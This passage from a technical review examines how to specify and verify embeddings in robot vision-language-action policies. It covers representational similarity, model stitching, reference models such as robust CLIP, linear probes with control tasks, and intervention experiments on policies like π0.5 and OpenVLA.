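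Separately trained models also never give exactly the same probabilities, and nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee that a matrix relates the models' embeddings. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this by constructing pairs of models whose embeddings no matrix relates, even though the KL divergence between their outputs, the standard measure of difference between probability distributions, is as small as one likes. The second model in each pair has its clusters of embeddings rearranged, along with the matching output vectors. As the output vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same answers, so the rearrangement barely changes the probabilities. In practice, image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs also had clearly dissimilar embeddings despite comparable accuracy.

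A follow-up by the same group, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), recovers a guarantee by comparing logits, the raw scores before they become probabilities. Close logits do imply embeddings that are nearly related by a matrix. KL divergence bounds the squared logit distance only through a factor that depends on the smallest probability τ that either model assigns:

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

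For a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, τ might be 0.00001 at best. A KL divergence of 0.001 then guarantees only that the squared distance is below about 53,000, which is a useless bound. This matters for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. In the experiments, students trained in the ordinary way could match the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that had been linearly readable in the teacher. If a robot company swapped in a distilled backbone, the expert could receive different inputs even though scores on visual questions stayed the same.

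#### Stitching and relative representations

In model stitching, researchers join the lower half of one network to the upper half of another with a small trained layer and check whether the combination still works. If it does, the two sets of embeddings seem interchangeable, and a robot company could use stitching as an acceptance test for a new backbone.

The test is too easy to pass. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that stitched small image classifiers could reach high accuracy even when the joined layers came from very different depths, provided the sending layer was the later one. They suspect that the stitch finds embeddings that differ from the receiving network's usual ones but lead to the same answer. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) also reports stitched embeddings that perform well despite being far outside the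 receiving network's normal range. If the expert is working from inputs unlike any in its training, good performance on the test images is little reassurance.

A relative representation describes an input by how similar its embedding is to the embeddings of chosen examples, called anchors, instead of by raw coordinates (*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, 2022). An engineer can at least read a statement like "cosine similarity of 0.8 to this photograph of a mug", and the similarity stays the same if someone rotates the whole space.

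Cosine similarity to an anchor can change when an invertible matrix is applied to the embeddings. In the toy example, the cosine similarity between z and an anchor at (1, 0) is 0.45 in the original coordinates and 0.83 after applying A. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that a freedom to rescale coordinates can make these similarities arbitrary in trained models too. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the training is at fault, since constraining embeddings to unit length removes this freedom. That is a fair defence for models trained with the constraint, but the next-token and flow losses in robot policies don't impose it. How to choose the anchors is also an open question.

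#### Convergence between large models

The most ambitious hope is that the problem will shrink as models improve. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) is that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, whatever their architecture or training data. If they do, a standards body might eventually specify that representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but concedes that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

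Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, are more cautious. They found that similarity scores rise with a network's width and depth even without real agreement, so they corrected each score by comparing it with scores for randomly mismatched inputs. After the correction, models still agreed on which inputs are near neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Measures of global similarity mostly lost their upward trend.

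Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) criticize that correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They attribute the loss of the trend partly to taking the best score over all pairs of layers. For one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend kept its sign when they compared fixed layers instead. They conclude that global convergence is an open question.

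A specification needs distances between embeddings to set tolerances, but whether models agree on those distances is disputed. Agreement on neighbours means only that two models both place a mug closer to a cup than to a plate, whereas a gripper must locate the handle to within millimetres. Even complete convergence wouldn't show that the shared representation was correct, because every model could have the same difficulty with transparent glass.

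### Using a trusted model as the specification

If no one can say what an embedding should be, one can still choose a model and require others to match it. Work on verifying neural networks has a formal version of this. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), a test network T is ε-equivalent to a reference network R on a set of inputs I if

$$\lVert R(x) - T(x)\rVert < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \in I$$

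*NeuroDiff* (2020) describes a tool for proving bounds on the difference between two networks' outputs, for example those of a network and its compressed copy. Using one network as the reference avoids much of the coordinate problem, because requirements can be written in that network's coordinates. The reference also supplies the expected output for any image, without human labels.

The best-developed example concerns CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common embedding space and serves as the vision encoder in many vision-language models. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can throw its embeddings off completely. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tune a copy φ so that its embedding of any slightly altered image z stays close to the original model's embedding of the clean image x:

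$$L(\phi,x) = \max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert \phi(z) - \phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Here ε limits the change to each pixel value, typically to 2 or 4 steps out of 255. They call the method FARE, and also prove what closeness buys. For any text t with embedding ψ(t), the cosine similarity between image and text changes by at most

$$\min\left(\frac{2}{\lVert\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\rVert},\ \frac{2}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}\right)\lVert\phi(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\rVert$$

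If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is at a distance of 1 from it, the similarity to any caption can change by at most 0.2. This guarantee about the embedding holds even for captions nobody has tested.

It also partly works in practice. Schlarmann and colleagues put the new encoder into LLaVA, a vision-language model, without retraining anything else. On a visual question benchmark, the score under attack at 4 steps rose from 0.0 to 30.5, while the score on clean images fell from 74.5 to 68.3. However, the closeness is only a training target. The method searches for the worst altered image in ten iterations, on training photographs, and doesn't prove a bound for images the robot will see later. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a FARE encoder's classification accuracy fell from 70.6% on clean images to 44.6% under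 attack at 2 steps and 18.6% at 4 steps, a strength it had not been trained for.

#### Teachers for robot policies

In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a robot policy, with a frozen vision model as the teacher. They fine-tuned OpenVLA with an extra loss that rewards similarity between its visual features and the teacher's. Average success in simulation rose from 53% to 61% with unfamiliar objects and instructions, and from 66% to 72% under visual changes.

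Because the two models' features differ in length, a projector has to convert one into the other. When Kachaev and colleagues trained the projector along with the policy, the first of those gains almost disappeared. They attribute this to the projector learning to imitate the teacher by itself, which left the policy's features largely unchanged. As with stitching, an assessor could therefore record a small distance to the reference and learn little about the backbone.

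The teacher may also be a bad example to copy. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aligned π0.5 with 11 off-the-shelf vision encoders on 16 simulated tasks. None raised success by more than one percentage point in familiar scenes, and all lowered it by 10 to 39 points when the scenes had new textures, lighting and distracting objects. One teacher was a model of 3D geometry, chosen because it should help a robot judge positions. The policy aligned to it failed mostly because of positioning errors during grasps.

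To explain this, Zhang and colleagues tested whether scenes that are close together in a teacher's feature space require similar motions. For each scene, they found its ten nearest neighbours and compared the expert demonstrator's next 50 actions in each. This score correlated strongly (0.87) with the aligned policy's success in altered scenes. All 11 encoders scored below π0.5 itself, so alignment was pulling π0.5 towards models whose features were less well organised. The score also explains the apparent conflict with the OpenVLA result. One of the encoders that harmed π0.5 improved a version of OpenVLA, which had a lower score to begin with.

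A reference model therefore provides an oracle for similarity to the reference, not for correctness. If the reference fails to detect a glass mug, a faithful copy will also miss it and still pass. The approach seems most useful for controlling changes. Suppose a company has thoroughly tested a policy with one frozen backbone and then receives a patched version of that backbone. A proven bound on the difference between the two backbones' outputs would show that the expert still receives almost the same inputs.

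How large a shift in the embedding is acceptable depends on the head. In the toy example, a shift of 0.02 in the first coordinate changes the speed by 0.01 metres per second. If the head's weight were 50 instead of 0.5, the same shift would change the speed by 1 metre per second.

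## What can probes read out of the embeddings?

A requirement such as "some linear readout recovers the mug's position to within a centimetre" still holds if the embedding's coordinates change, because an engineer can adjust the readout's weights to match. Engineers test such requirements with a probe, a small model trained to predict a known fact from a frozen network's embeddings. Researchers have reported high probe scores for object positions, distance and contact in robot policies, but some of these scores are weaker evidence than they appear.

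### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the embeddings contain the distance from the gripper to the mug. She freezes the policy's weights so that the same images and instruction always produce the same embeddings. She runs the robot through many episodes, each a single attempt at a task, and records the embeddings and the true distance at every time step. The true distance comes from a simulator or a motion-capture system. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) builds such a data set for π0.5 by pairing the label at each time step with the outputs of all the policy's layers.

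The engineer then picks one layer and fits one weight for each coordinate of its output z, plus a constant, to estimate the fact ζ:

$$\hat\zeta = w^\top z + b$$

She chooses w and b to minimize the error on the training episodes. For a yes-or-no fact, a sigmoid function σ turns the sum into a probability. She then applies the same weights to held-out episodes and compares the results with the true values.

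The formula takes one vector, but most interfaces carry hundreds, one for each token. Researchers pick a single token, average over a group of tokens, or apply the same weights to every token and keep the highest result.

Keeping the probe linear limits how much computation it can add. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an embedding preserves all of the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Rho's action expert receives more numbers than the cameras supply, so a large network trained on those numbers might locate a mug much as it would in the original images. The engineer could then learn little from its score about what the backbone had contributed.

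### Object and action facts in OpenVLA

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the method to OpenVLA in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*. OpenVLA's language model produces 33 hidden states, one from the embedding layer and 32 from the transformer layers, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. They trained two probes on each hidden state, 66 in all. One predicts the state of the objects as 224 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the bowl is on the plate or a drawer is open. The other predicts 12 facts about the action, such as whether the gripper is holding the bowl or should be moving towards the plate.

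The data came from ten simulated tasks in which the robot picks up a black bowl from a described place and puts it on a plate. Lu and colleagues ran OpenVLA until they had five successful episodes of each task, and a program used the simulator's records to label every frame. They assigned each episode entirely to either training or testing. Accuracy was above 0.90 at most layers for both object facts and action facts. Object facts were not readable in earlier layers than action facts, contrary to what they had expected. They also connected the probes from the two best layers to DIARC, a symbolic reasoning system that could flag contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on the plate and in the drawer.

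Later work treats results like these as settled. For example, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) lists one object resting on another among the states decodable from OpenVLA. But an accuracy of 0.90 is impressive only if guessing would be much less accurate.

Lu and colleagues dropped any fact that was true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames. They kept everything in between and did not balance the classes. For a fact that is true in a fraction q of frames, a probe that ignores the embedding and always gives the commoner answer has an accuracy of

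$$\max(q,\ 1-q)$$

If eight facts out of ten are true in 97% of frames and the other two in 60%, this constant guess averages 0.896. Lu and colleagues don't report what it would score on their data, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.90 depends on the embeddings.

The probes on later hidden states probably recover something beyond the base rates. The probes on the first hidden state did significantly worse than the rest, but a constant guess, which uses only the term b, would score the same at every layer.

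The probes may be reading something other than the positions of objects. Everything except the two black bowls starts in the same place in all ten tasks, and the robot always carries a bowl to the plate. A probe could therefore get most of the labels right by identifying the task and how far the robot has progressed through it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the data vary too little and that this makes the classification much easier.

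Failed episodes are also missing, although they matter most for safety. We can't tell from fifty successful episodes whether the probe for "grasped" would switch off if the arm dropped the bowl halfway or would keep following the usual schedule.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang devised a check on how much a probe learns by itself. Their original example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns one of 45 grammatical tags to each word. For the control task, they give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. Grammar is no help with these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

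$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{task}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the second could have learned almost any labelling. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The language model's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

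In robot episodes, the moment within a task can take the place of a vocabulary. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for a similar problem in the reasoning chains of language models, where position in the chain partly predicts the label. The first gives all states at one position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by recovering the position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves only the relationship between position and label.

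For OpenVLA, the second control would be to shuffle the "grasped" labels among all episodes of one task at, say, step 40. A probe that did much better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones must be using the scene. Lu and colleagues' data could hardly support this test, because five successful runs of the same task probably have mostly the same label at step 40, so shuffling would change few of them.

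A distance needs a slightly different score. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true values, refits the probe, repeats this ten times and averages the errors. It then reports the proportion of that error which the real probe removes:

$$\mathrm{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{probe error}}{\text{control error}}$$

A value of 1 means a perfect readout, and 0 means that the probe does no better than one trained on shuffled distances.

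In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probing method that had looked the most selective by another test scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective. The paper therefore questions whether the score on random tags reflects the probe alone. An embedding that makes each word easy to identify also makes random tags easier to memorise. Low selectivity is still a useful warning for an assessor because, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, it leaves open whether the probe relied on something irrelevant.

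### Distance and contact

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) has the best evidence so far on distance. It studies MolmoBot, whose action expert reads every layer of the backbone. The backbone receives the instruction and pictures from two cameras, but no joint readings, so it can only get distances from the images. The researchers moved the target object to as many as 16 places in each of about 900 simulated scenes, then fitted linear probes to the backbone's final token at layer 21. In houses excluded from the fit, the probes' error was about 1.3 centimetres when the gripper was within 15 centimetres of the object, and about 3.6 centimetres when it was between 15 and 70 centimetres away.

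These figures required two probes, whose weight vectors are nearly perpendicular. Each probe tracks distance only within its own range, so a specification would need a separate readout and tolerance for each range.

The choice of baseline also matters a lot in this study. A probe for the direction from gripper to target had a median error of 11.7 degrees. Always guessing the average direction gives an error of 33.1 degrees, but guessing the average for each scene gives 19.0. The probe for the target's position had an R² of 0.75 overall (0 means no better than guessing the mean) and 0.57 within a single scene. Part of the higher score came from identifying the scene, since table height varies only between scenes.

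The probe identified whether the gripper was touching the target with 91.3% accuracy, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common answer. Contact normally happens at a predictable point in a grasp, so the researchers also changed its timing by teleporting the object into the open gripper early or pulling it away during a grasp. The probe still detected contact well above chance. This is better evidence than a shuffled control because it breaks the link between contact and timing in the environment itself.

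The researchers also found much of this geometry when they analysed π0.5 and MolmoAct2 on recordings of real robots. Those recordings don't include the object's true position, so distance there means distance to the point where the gripper later grasped the object. The 1.3-centimetre figure comes from simulation.

The distance and position probes also concern the object named in the instruction. When the researchers fitted one position readout to all visible objects, it did not track the target as the target moved within a scene. For objects the instruction didn't mention, they could detect only whether the object was present in a particular image patch. An instruction to put the mug on the tray doesn't mention a person standing nearby, so centimetre accuracy for the mug is poor evidence that a probe could accurately read the distance to that person's hand.

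A requirement must also state when the distance applies. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) probed OpenVLA-OFT on one task with two mugs, using 788 states from 50 layouts. The probes could read the current mug positions in held-out episodes, with an R² between 0.58 and 0.97 depending on the mug and the axis. A probe that used only the current embedding predicted the mugs' heights after the next eight actions with an R² of 0.64 and 0.62. Adding a term for the planned actions raised this to 0.95 and 0.96. A readout of the present scene is therefore not enough if the hazard depends on where the arm will be at the end of a chunk.

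### Force

An assessor might also want to know how hard the robot is pressing. In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) tested 13 frozen models, including OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T N1.7, on video with synchronised force measurements. The larger of their two data sets covers more than 140 robot tasks. They measured contact detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen moment of contact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen moment without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, regardless of how often contact occurs in the data.

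π0 reached 0.742 and GR00T N1.7 reached 0.726. However, a reference that saw no video and only knew the average force for each task reached 0.678, so knowing the task accounts for much of the result. For the amount of force during contact, both policies had an R² slightly below zero, which is worse than always guessing the mean. The best model of any kind, the video encoder V-JEPA 2.1, explained at most 17% of the variance. Present embeddings would therefore fail any useful requirement on force.

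Developers may be able to train embeddings to encode a quantity they lack. When Tristram and colleagues fine-tuned V-JEPA 2.1 on force labels, R² rose from 0.10 to 0.23 on the same data set. That is still low, but the gain was larger than the gain from robot training without force labels.

### People

Nobody seems to have published a probe for people in a robot policy's embeddings. The closest work is *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026), which probed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, for hazards on construction sites. Zhou made 355 pairs of images by pasting the same worker into a photograph twice, once near an excavator and once far from it. A linear probe on language layer 21 separated near from far with an AUROC of 0.823. Zhou kept both images of each pair in the same part of the data split, so the probe could not benefit from being fitted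 to one image and tested on the other.

On 140 unedited photographs, the same probe scored 0.521, close to guessing. These real scenes had several workers, varied viewpoints and partly hidden people, and the labels came from human judgements of the excavator's reach instead of distances in the image. A probe can therefore pass a careful test on held-out scenes but fail on a different kind of image.

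Probing for a worker's presence seems to have worked much better, with an AUROC of 1.000 in cross-validation and a detection rate of 96.4% on the unedited photographs. But all 140 of those photographs contained a worker, so a probe that always predicted a worker would have scored 100%. In the cross-validation set, the pictures with and without a worker apparently came from different image collections, so the probe may partly have been telling the collections apart. To check whether it detects workers, an assessor would need photographs of the same places with and without people.

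### Finding features without labels

A probe finds only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled embeddings. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* describes its two halves, an encoder that turns each vector x into a code f, with almost every entry zero, and a decoder that rebuilds the vector from the code. In the version that Zhou used,

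$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the 32 largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the difference between x and its reconstruction. Ideally, each dictionary entry, or feature, corresponds to one recognisable thing, which a person can name by looking at the images that activate it.

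This partly worked for objects. Zhou's best single feature for detecting a worker had an AUROC of 0.857. The best single feature for distinguishing near from far reached only 0.548, although the linear probe on the same layer reached 0.823. The spatial relation was spread over many features, so an engineer browsing the dictionary would probably have missed it.

Features may also be too specific. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) sorts the features of robot policies into those that respond to the present situation across many episodes, those that predict what comes next, and those that have memorised a particular episode or object. The last kind is no use in a requirement about new scenes. The dictionary is not a stable reference either. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose whose title states that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data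 learn different features. A requirement on "feature 812" would therefore have much the same problem as one on coordinate 1,007. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for suggesting quantities that an engineer can label and probe.

### Turning a probe into a requirement

A candidate requirement for the robot with the mug might read: in domain D, the distance from the gripper to the nearest visible person is recoverable from the embeddings within e metres in a fraction p of cases. In symbols,

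$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big(\,|w^\top z(x)+b-d(x)|\le e\,\big)\ \ge\ p$$

where z(x) is the embedding for input x and d(x) is the true distance. Unlike a limit on one coordinate, this is comprehensible to the engineer responsible for the robot's motions. It has a unit and a tolerance, and a tape measure can serve as the oracle.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* similarly counts a fact as present if the best readout of a given type has an average error below ε. For safety, the average needs replacing because it can hide rare, large errors. For example, 99 perfect readings and one that is wrong by 2 metres have an average error of 2 centimetres. The definition also needs to specify one particular readout, with its layer, tokens and weights fixed before the test. Otherwise, an engineer who tries 33 layers and reports the best has partly fitted the probe to the test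 data.

The requirement may need different limits for overestimates and underestimates of the distance to a person, because overestimates are more dangerous. It must also specify what the readout should return when nobody is in view, perhaps a fixed maximum. D must cover the people, clothing, postures, lighting and camera positions that the robot will encounter. If the developer fine-tunes the backbone, the team must repeat the test and may have to refit the weights.

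Even a requirement that the backbone passes would cover only one quantity, and it would not show that the action expert uses it.

#### The data needed to verify it

The test set should contain people at measured distances in places that weren't used for fitting, with labels from a motion-capture or depth system that doesn't rely on the policy. It should also include the same places without people, people who are partly hidden, and episodes in which the robot fails. The proximity probe collapsed on unedited photographs, which is a good reason to record all of this with the robot's own cameras.

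The number of cases depends on p. If n independent cases all pass, the engineer can claim a success rate of at least p with 95% confidence when

$$p^{\,n} \le 0.05$$

For p = 0.99 this takes 299 cases, and for p = 0.999 it takes 2,995. A robot that records several frames a second could collect that many in minutes, but the frames would not be independent, because consecutive frames show the same person in the same coat in the same light. If the probe misjudges a dark coat against a dark wall, it will probably do so in every frame of the episode.

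Statisticians approximate the loss with an effective sample size. For n frames in episodes of m frames each, where ρ is the correlation between errors in the same episode,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Fifty episodes of 100 frames make 5,000 frames. With ρ = 0.5, they carry about as much information as 99 independent cases, far short of 299.

The same reasoning applies to error bars. Tristram and colleagues estimated theirs by repeatedly resampling whole scenes, or whole groups of recordings with the same operator and task, instead of single frames. On their smaller data set, which had six evaluation environments, the standard errors for force were often as large as the differences between models.

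The simplest solution is to count episodes and require the error to stay within e throughout each one. Even if Lu and colleagues had tested on all 50 of their episodes and every one had passed, the result would support a p of only about 0.94. This figure still treats the 50 episodes as independent, although they share ten tasks and nearly the same layout.

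## Does the robot act on what a probe can read?

A probe can read a fact from the embeddings even if the action expert doesn't use it. The toy robot's head sets the arm's speed to half the first of two coordinates. If the second coordinate holds the exact distance to the nearest person, a probe with weights (0, 1) recovers that distance without error. But the head gives the second coordinate a weight of zero, so the arm moves at the same speed whether the person is two metres or ten centimetres away.

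Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define the two properties separately. A feature ξ is a measurable attribute of the robot's behaviour. It is observable at layer ℓ if a single map f gives its value for every input in some collection. It is controllable to a target set C if a single map g can edit the hidden states so that the behaviour lands in C, again for every input:

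$$f(x_\ell)=\xi(\tau), \qquad X_\ell \leftarrow g(X_\ell)\ \Rightarrow\ \xi(\tilde\tau)\in C$$

Here X_ℓ holds the hidden states, x_ℓ is their average over all tokens, τ is the robot's trajectory without the edit, and τ̃ is its trajectory with the edit. Buurmeijer and colleagues call the properties independent and acknowledge that neither holds exactly in practice. A high probe score is evidence only that a feature is observable.

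To find out whether a policy uses a fact, researchers have to change something inside the network and see how the robot's motion changes, if at all. They can remove information, copy activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs) from one run into another, or push the embeddings along a chosen direction.

### Instructions that policies encode but don't follow

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of the gap. The researchers used LIBERO-Object, a set of ten simulated scenes in which the robot puts a grocery item in a basket. Each scene has one standard target. They kept the scene and the robot's starting position the same but named a different object in the instruction, for instance milk instead of ketchup. The new target was always visible, within reach and among the objects in the training data.

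They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict future video frames. They repeated the test with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on real robots in six scenes.

| Policy and setting | Headed for the original object | Headed for the named object | Completed the task with the original object | Completed the task with the named object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
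| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 86.5% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| π0.5, real robot | 80.8% | 10.8% | 74.2% | 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-Object | 96.5% | 1.3% | 90.9% | 0.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 94.2% | 4.2% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| FastWAM, LIBERO-Object | 98.3% | 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA, LIBERO-Object | 96.3% | 1.8% | 84.4% | 1.3% |

The instruction has some effect on what the policies do. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate on the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object. It fell from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal, where all the tasks share one scene and the policy can't infer the task from the image. They also applied each policy's own output layers to hidden states partway through the action computation. The predicted motions changed with the instruction, but this analysis used one successful episode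 per policy and measured only how much the motions changed, not whether they were directed towards the named object.

Linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 recovered the named object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning. However, the probes' input was the hidden state averaged over the instruction's tokens, which include the object's name, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the word. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not show that the policy has connected the name with the right object in the image.

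They then estimated how much each input token contributes to the action:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{\lVert e_{ij}\rVert}{\sum_{j'}\lVert e_{ij'}\rVert}$$

where e_ij is the total that action position i takes from token j through attention, summed over all layers and heads. For π0.5, the instruction's tokens made up 25.6% to 27.9% of the contribution on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0 (a simulated two-armed benchmark) and 9.7% on the real robot. The figures for GR00T N1.7 were 18.5% to 23.4%, about 12% and 13.5%.

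A small share does not necessarily mean a small influence. π0.5's share hardly varied across LIBERO, but giving it a random sentence lowered its success rate by 14 percentage points on the suite of longer tasks and by 86 on LIBERO-Goal.

Fine-tuning also changed what the instruction tokens' hidden states mainly vary with. Jiang and colleagues split these states into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variation the scene explains, how much the named object explains, and how much they explain together. The part that only one of them can explain is

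$$U_{\text{scene}}=R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{object}}, \qquad U_{\text{object}}=R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{scene}}$$

If the scene alone explains 70% of the variation, the object alone 20% and both together 85%, then 65% is unique to the scene and 15% to the object. After fine-tuning, the scene's unique part grew and the object's shrank in all 12 components, at every layer Jiang and colleagues analysed from the second onwards. This fits the behaviour, since a policy that has learned to infer its task from the scene would go for the usual object. But they say they have not established a causal mechanism. They changed the instructions given to the policies but did not alter the policies' internal activations.

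Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar gap for negation. In each of the five vision-language-action policies they studied, a linear probe could tell with over 99% accuracy what kind of prompt the policy had received. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 episodes, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction. This policy would have met a safety requirement that specified only that a probe could detect the word "don't".

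### Removing information

To remove what a linear probe reads, an engineer can delete the part of the embedding that lies along the probe's weight vector w:

$$z' = z-\frac{w^\top z}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

After the deletion, the probe's output is the same for every scene. If the robot's behaviour changes, the deleted part mattered in some way. If nothing changes, the policy may not use the fact, or it may have another copy of it. Copies seem to be common. When Grant and colleagues deleted single features found by sparse autoencoders, 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations showed no effect, depending on the policy. They take this as a sign that the policies spread concepts over several features.

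In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test that blocks a whole route through the network by preventing some tokens from attending to others. The table gives π0.5's success rates, each over 200 episodes. LIBERO-10 is the suite of longer tasks.

| Attention blocked in π0.5 | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| From the action expert to the text | 96.5% | 39.0% |
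| From the action expert to the images | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Between text and images in the backbone | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Between text and images, and from the expert to the text | 10.5% | 71.5% |

On LIBERO-Goal, where the robot needs the instruction, the expert did just as well without reading the text, but success collapsed when text and images could not exchange information inside the backbone. The backbone probably writes the instruction into the image tokens, and the expert reads it from there. If so, the attention shares that Jiang and colleagues measured understate the instruction's influence, because they attribute this part of it to the images. A probe on the text tokens would also be reading a copy of the instruction that the expert hardly needs.

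The LIBERO-10 results show that removal experiments can be misleading. Blocking the exchange between text and images reduced success to zero, but hiding the text from the expert as well brought success back up to 71.5%. The policy therefore can't have failed because it lacked information it needed. Text embeddings computed without the images were probably so unusual that they disrupted the expert.

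OpenVLA, which has no separate expert, gave almost the opposite result. Hiding the text while the model generated actions reduced success to zero on all four suites, while hiding the images left success rates between 1.0% and 44.0%. An assessor therefore can't assume that a finding about which information matters in one policy holds for another. Shi and colleagues say their method tests what is necessary under one particular intervention, and they leave tests of what is sufficient to future work.

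### Swapping activations between runs

Copying activations tests sufficiency. The researcher records a policy's activations during run A, then writes them over the activations in run B at each time step t:

$$H^{B}_{t}\leftarrow H^{A}_{t}$$

If run B then shows the behaviour of run A, the copied activations were enough to produce it.

Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction and copied in backbone activations from runs with the correct instruction. Success rose from 6% to 80% on LIBERO-Goal, close to the 90% that the policy achieves with the instruction, and from 22% to 70% on LIBERO-Object. Because they replaced the activations in every backbone layer, this shows that the embeddings as a whole convey the task, but it doesn't show which part of them does. Editing only the activations at the instruction's token positions also restored the choice of goal in four of the five architectures,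 while random edits of matching size and edits taken from the wrong task did not. This is the best evidence from these experiments that the action side uses something specific in the backbone's outputs.

For their main result, the researchers recorded the action expert's activations during one task and replayed them while π0.5 received images of a different scene and a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the motion matched the recorded task better than the requested one. On a real UR10e arm with replay, the arm performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials for one pair of tasks and 18 of 26 with the tasks reversed. It never did so in 49 trials without replay. When the researchers moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, even when its gripper closed on nothing.

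Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores motor programs tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace. This seems too strong, because they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer expert at all 50 action positions. Overwriting layers so close to the output is nearly the same as replaying the recorded motor commands, which would make any robot miss a displaced object. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the backbone supplies. The rate was also much lower in other policies, at 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA.

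The control experiment is more useful to an assessor. In 200 simulated episodes, the researchers replaced the recorded activations with random ones of the same size. The motion then matched the recorded task only 45.5% of the time, which is about chance, but success at the requested task still fell from 95% to 30% on LIBERO-Goal and from 92% to zero on LIBERO-Object. A robot that fails after an intervention may therefore be failing only because the intervention disrupted its computation. Evidence that the robot uses what a probe reads requires a predicted change in behaviour that an equally large random change to the activations does not produce.

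#### Using the previous camera frame

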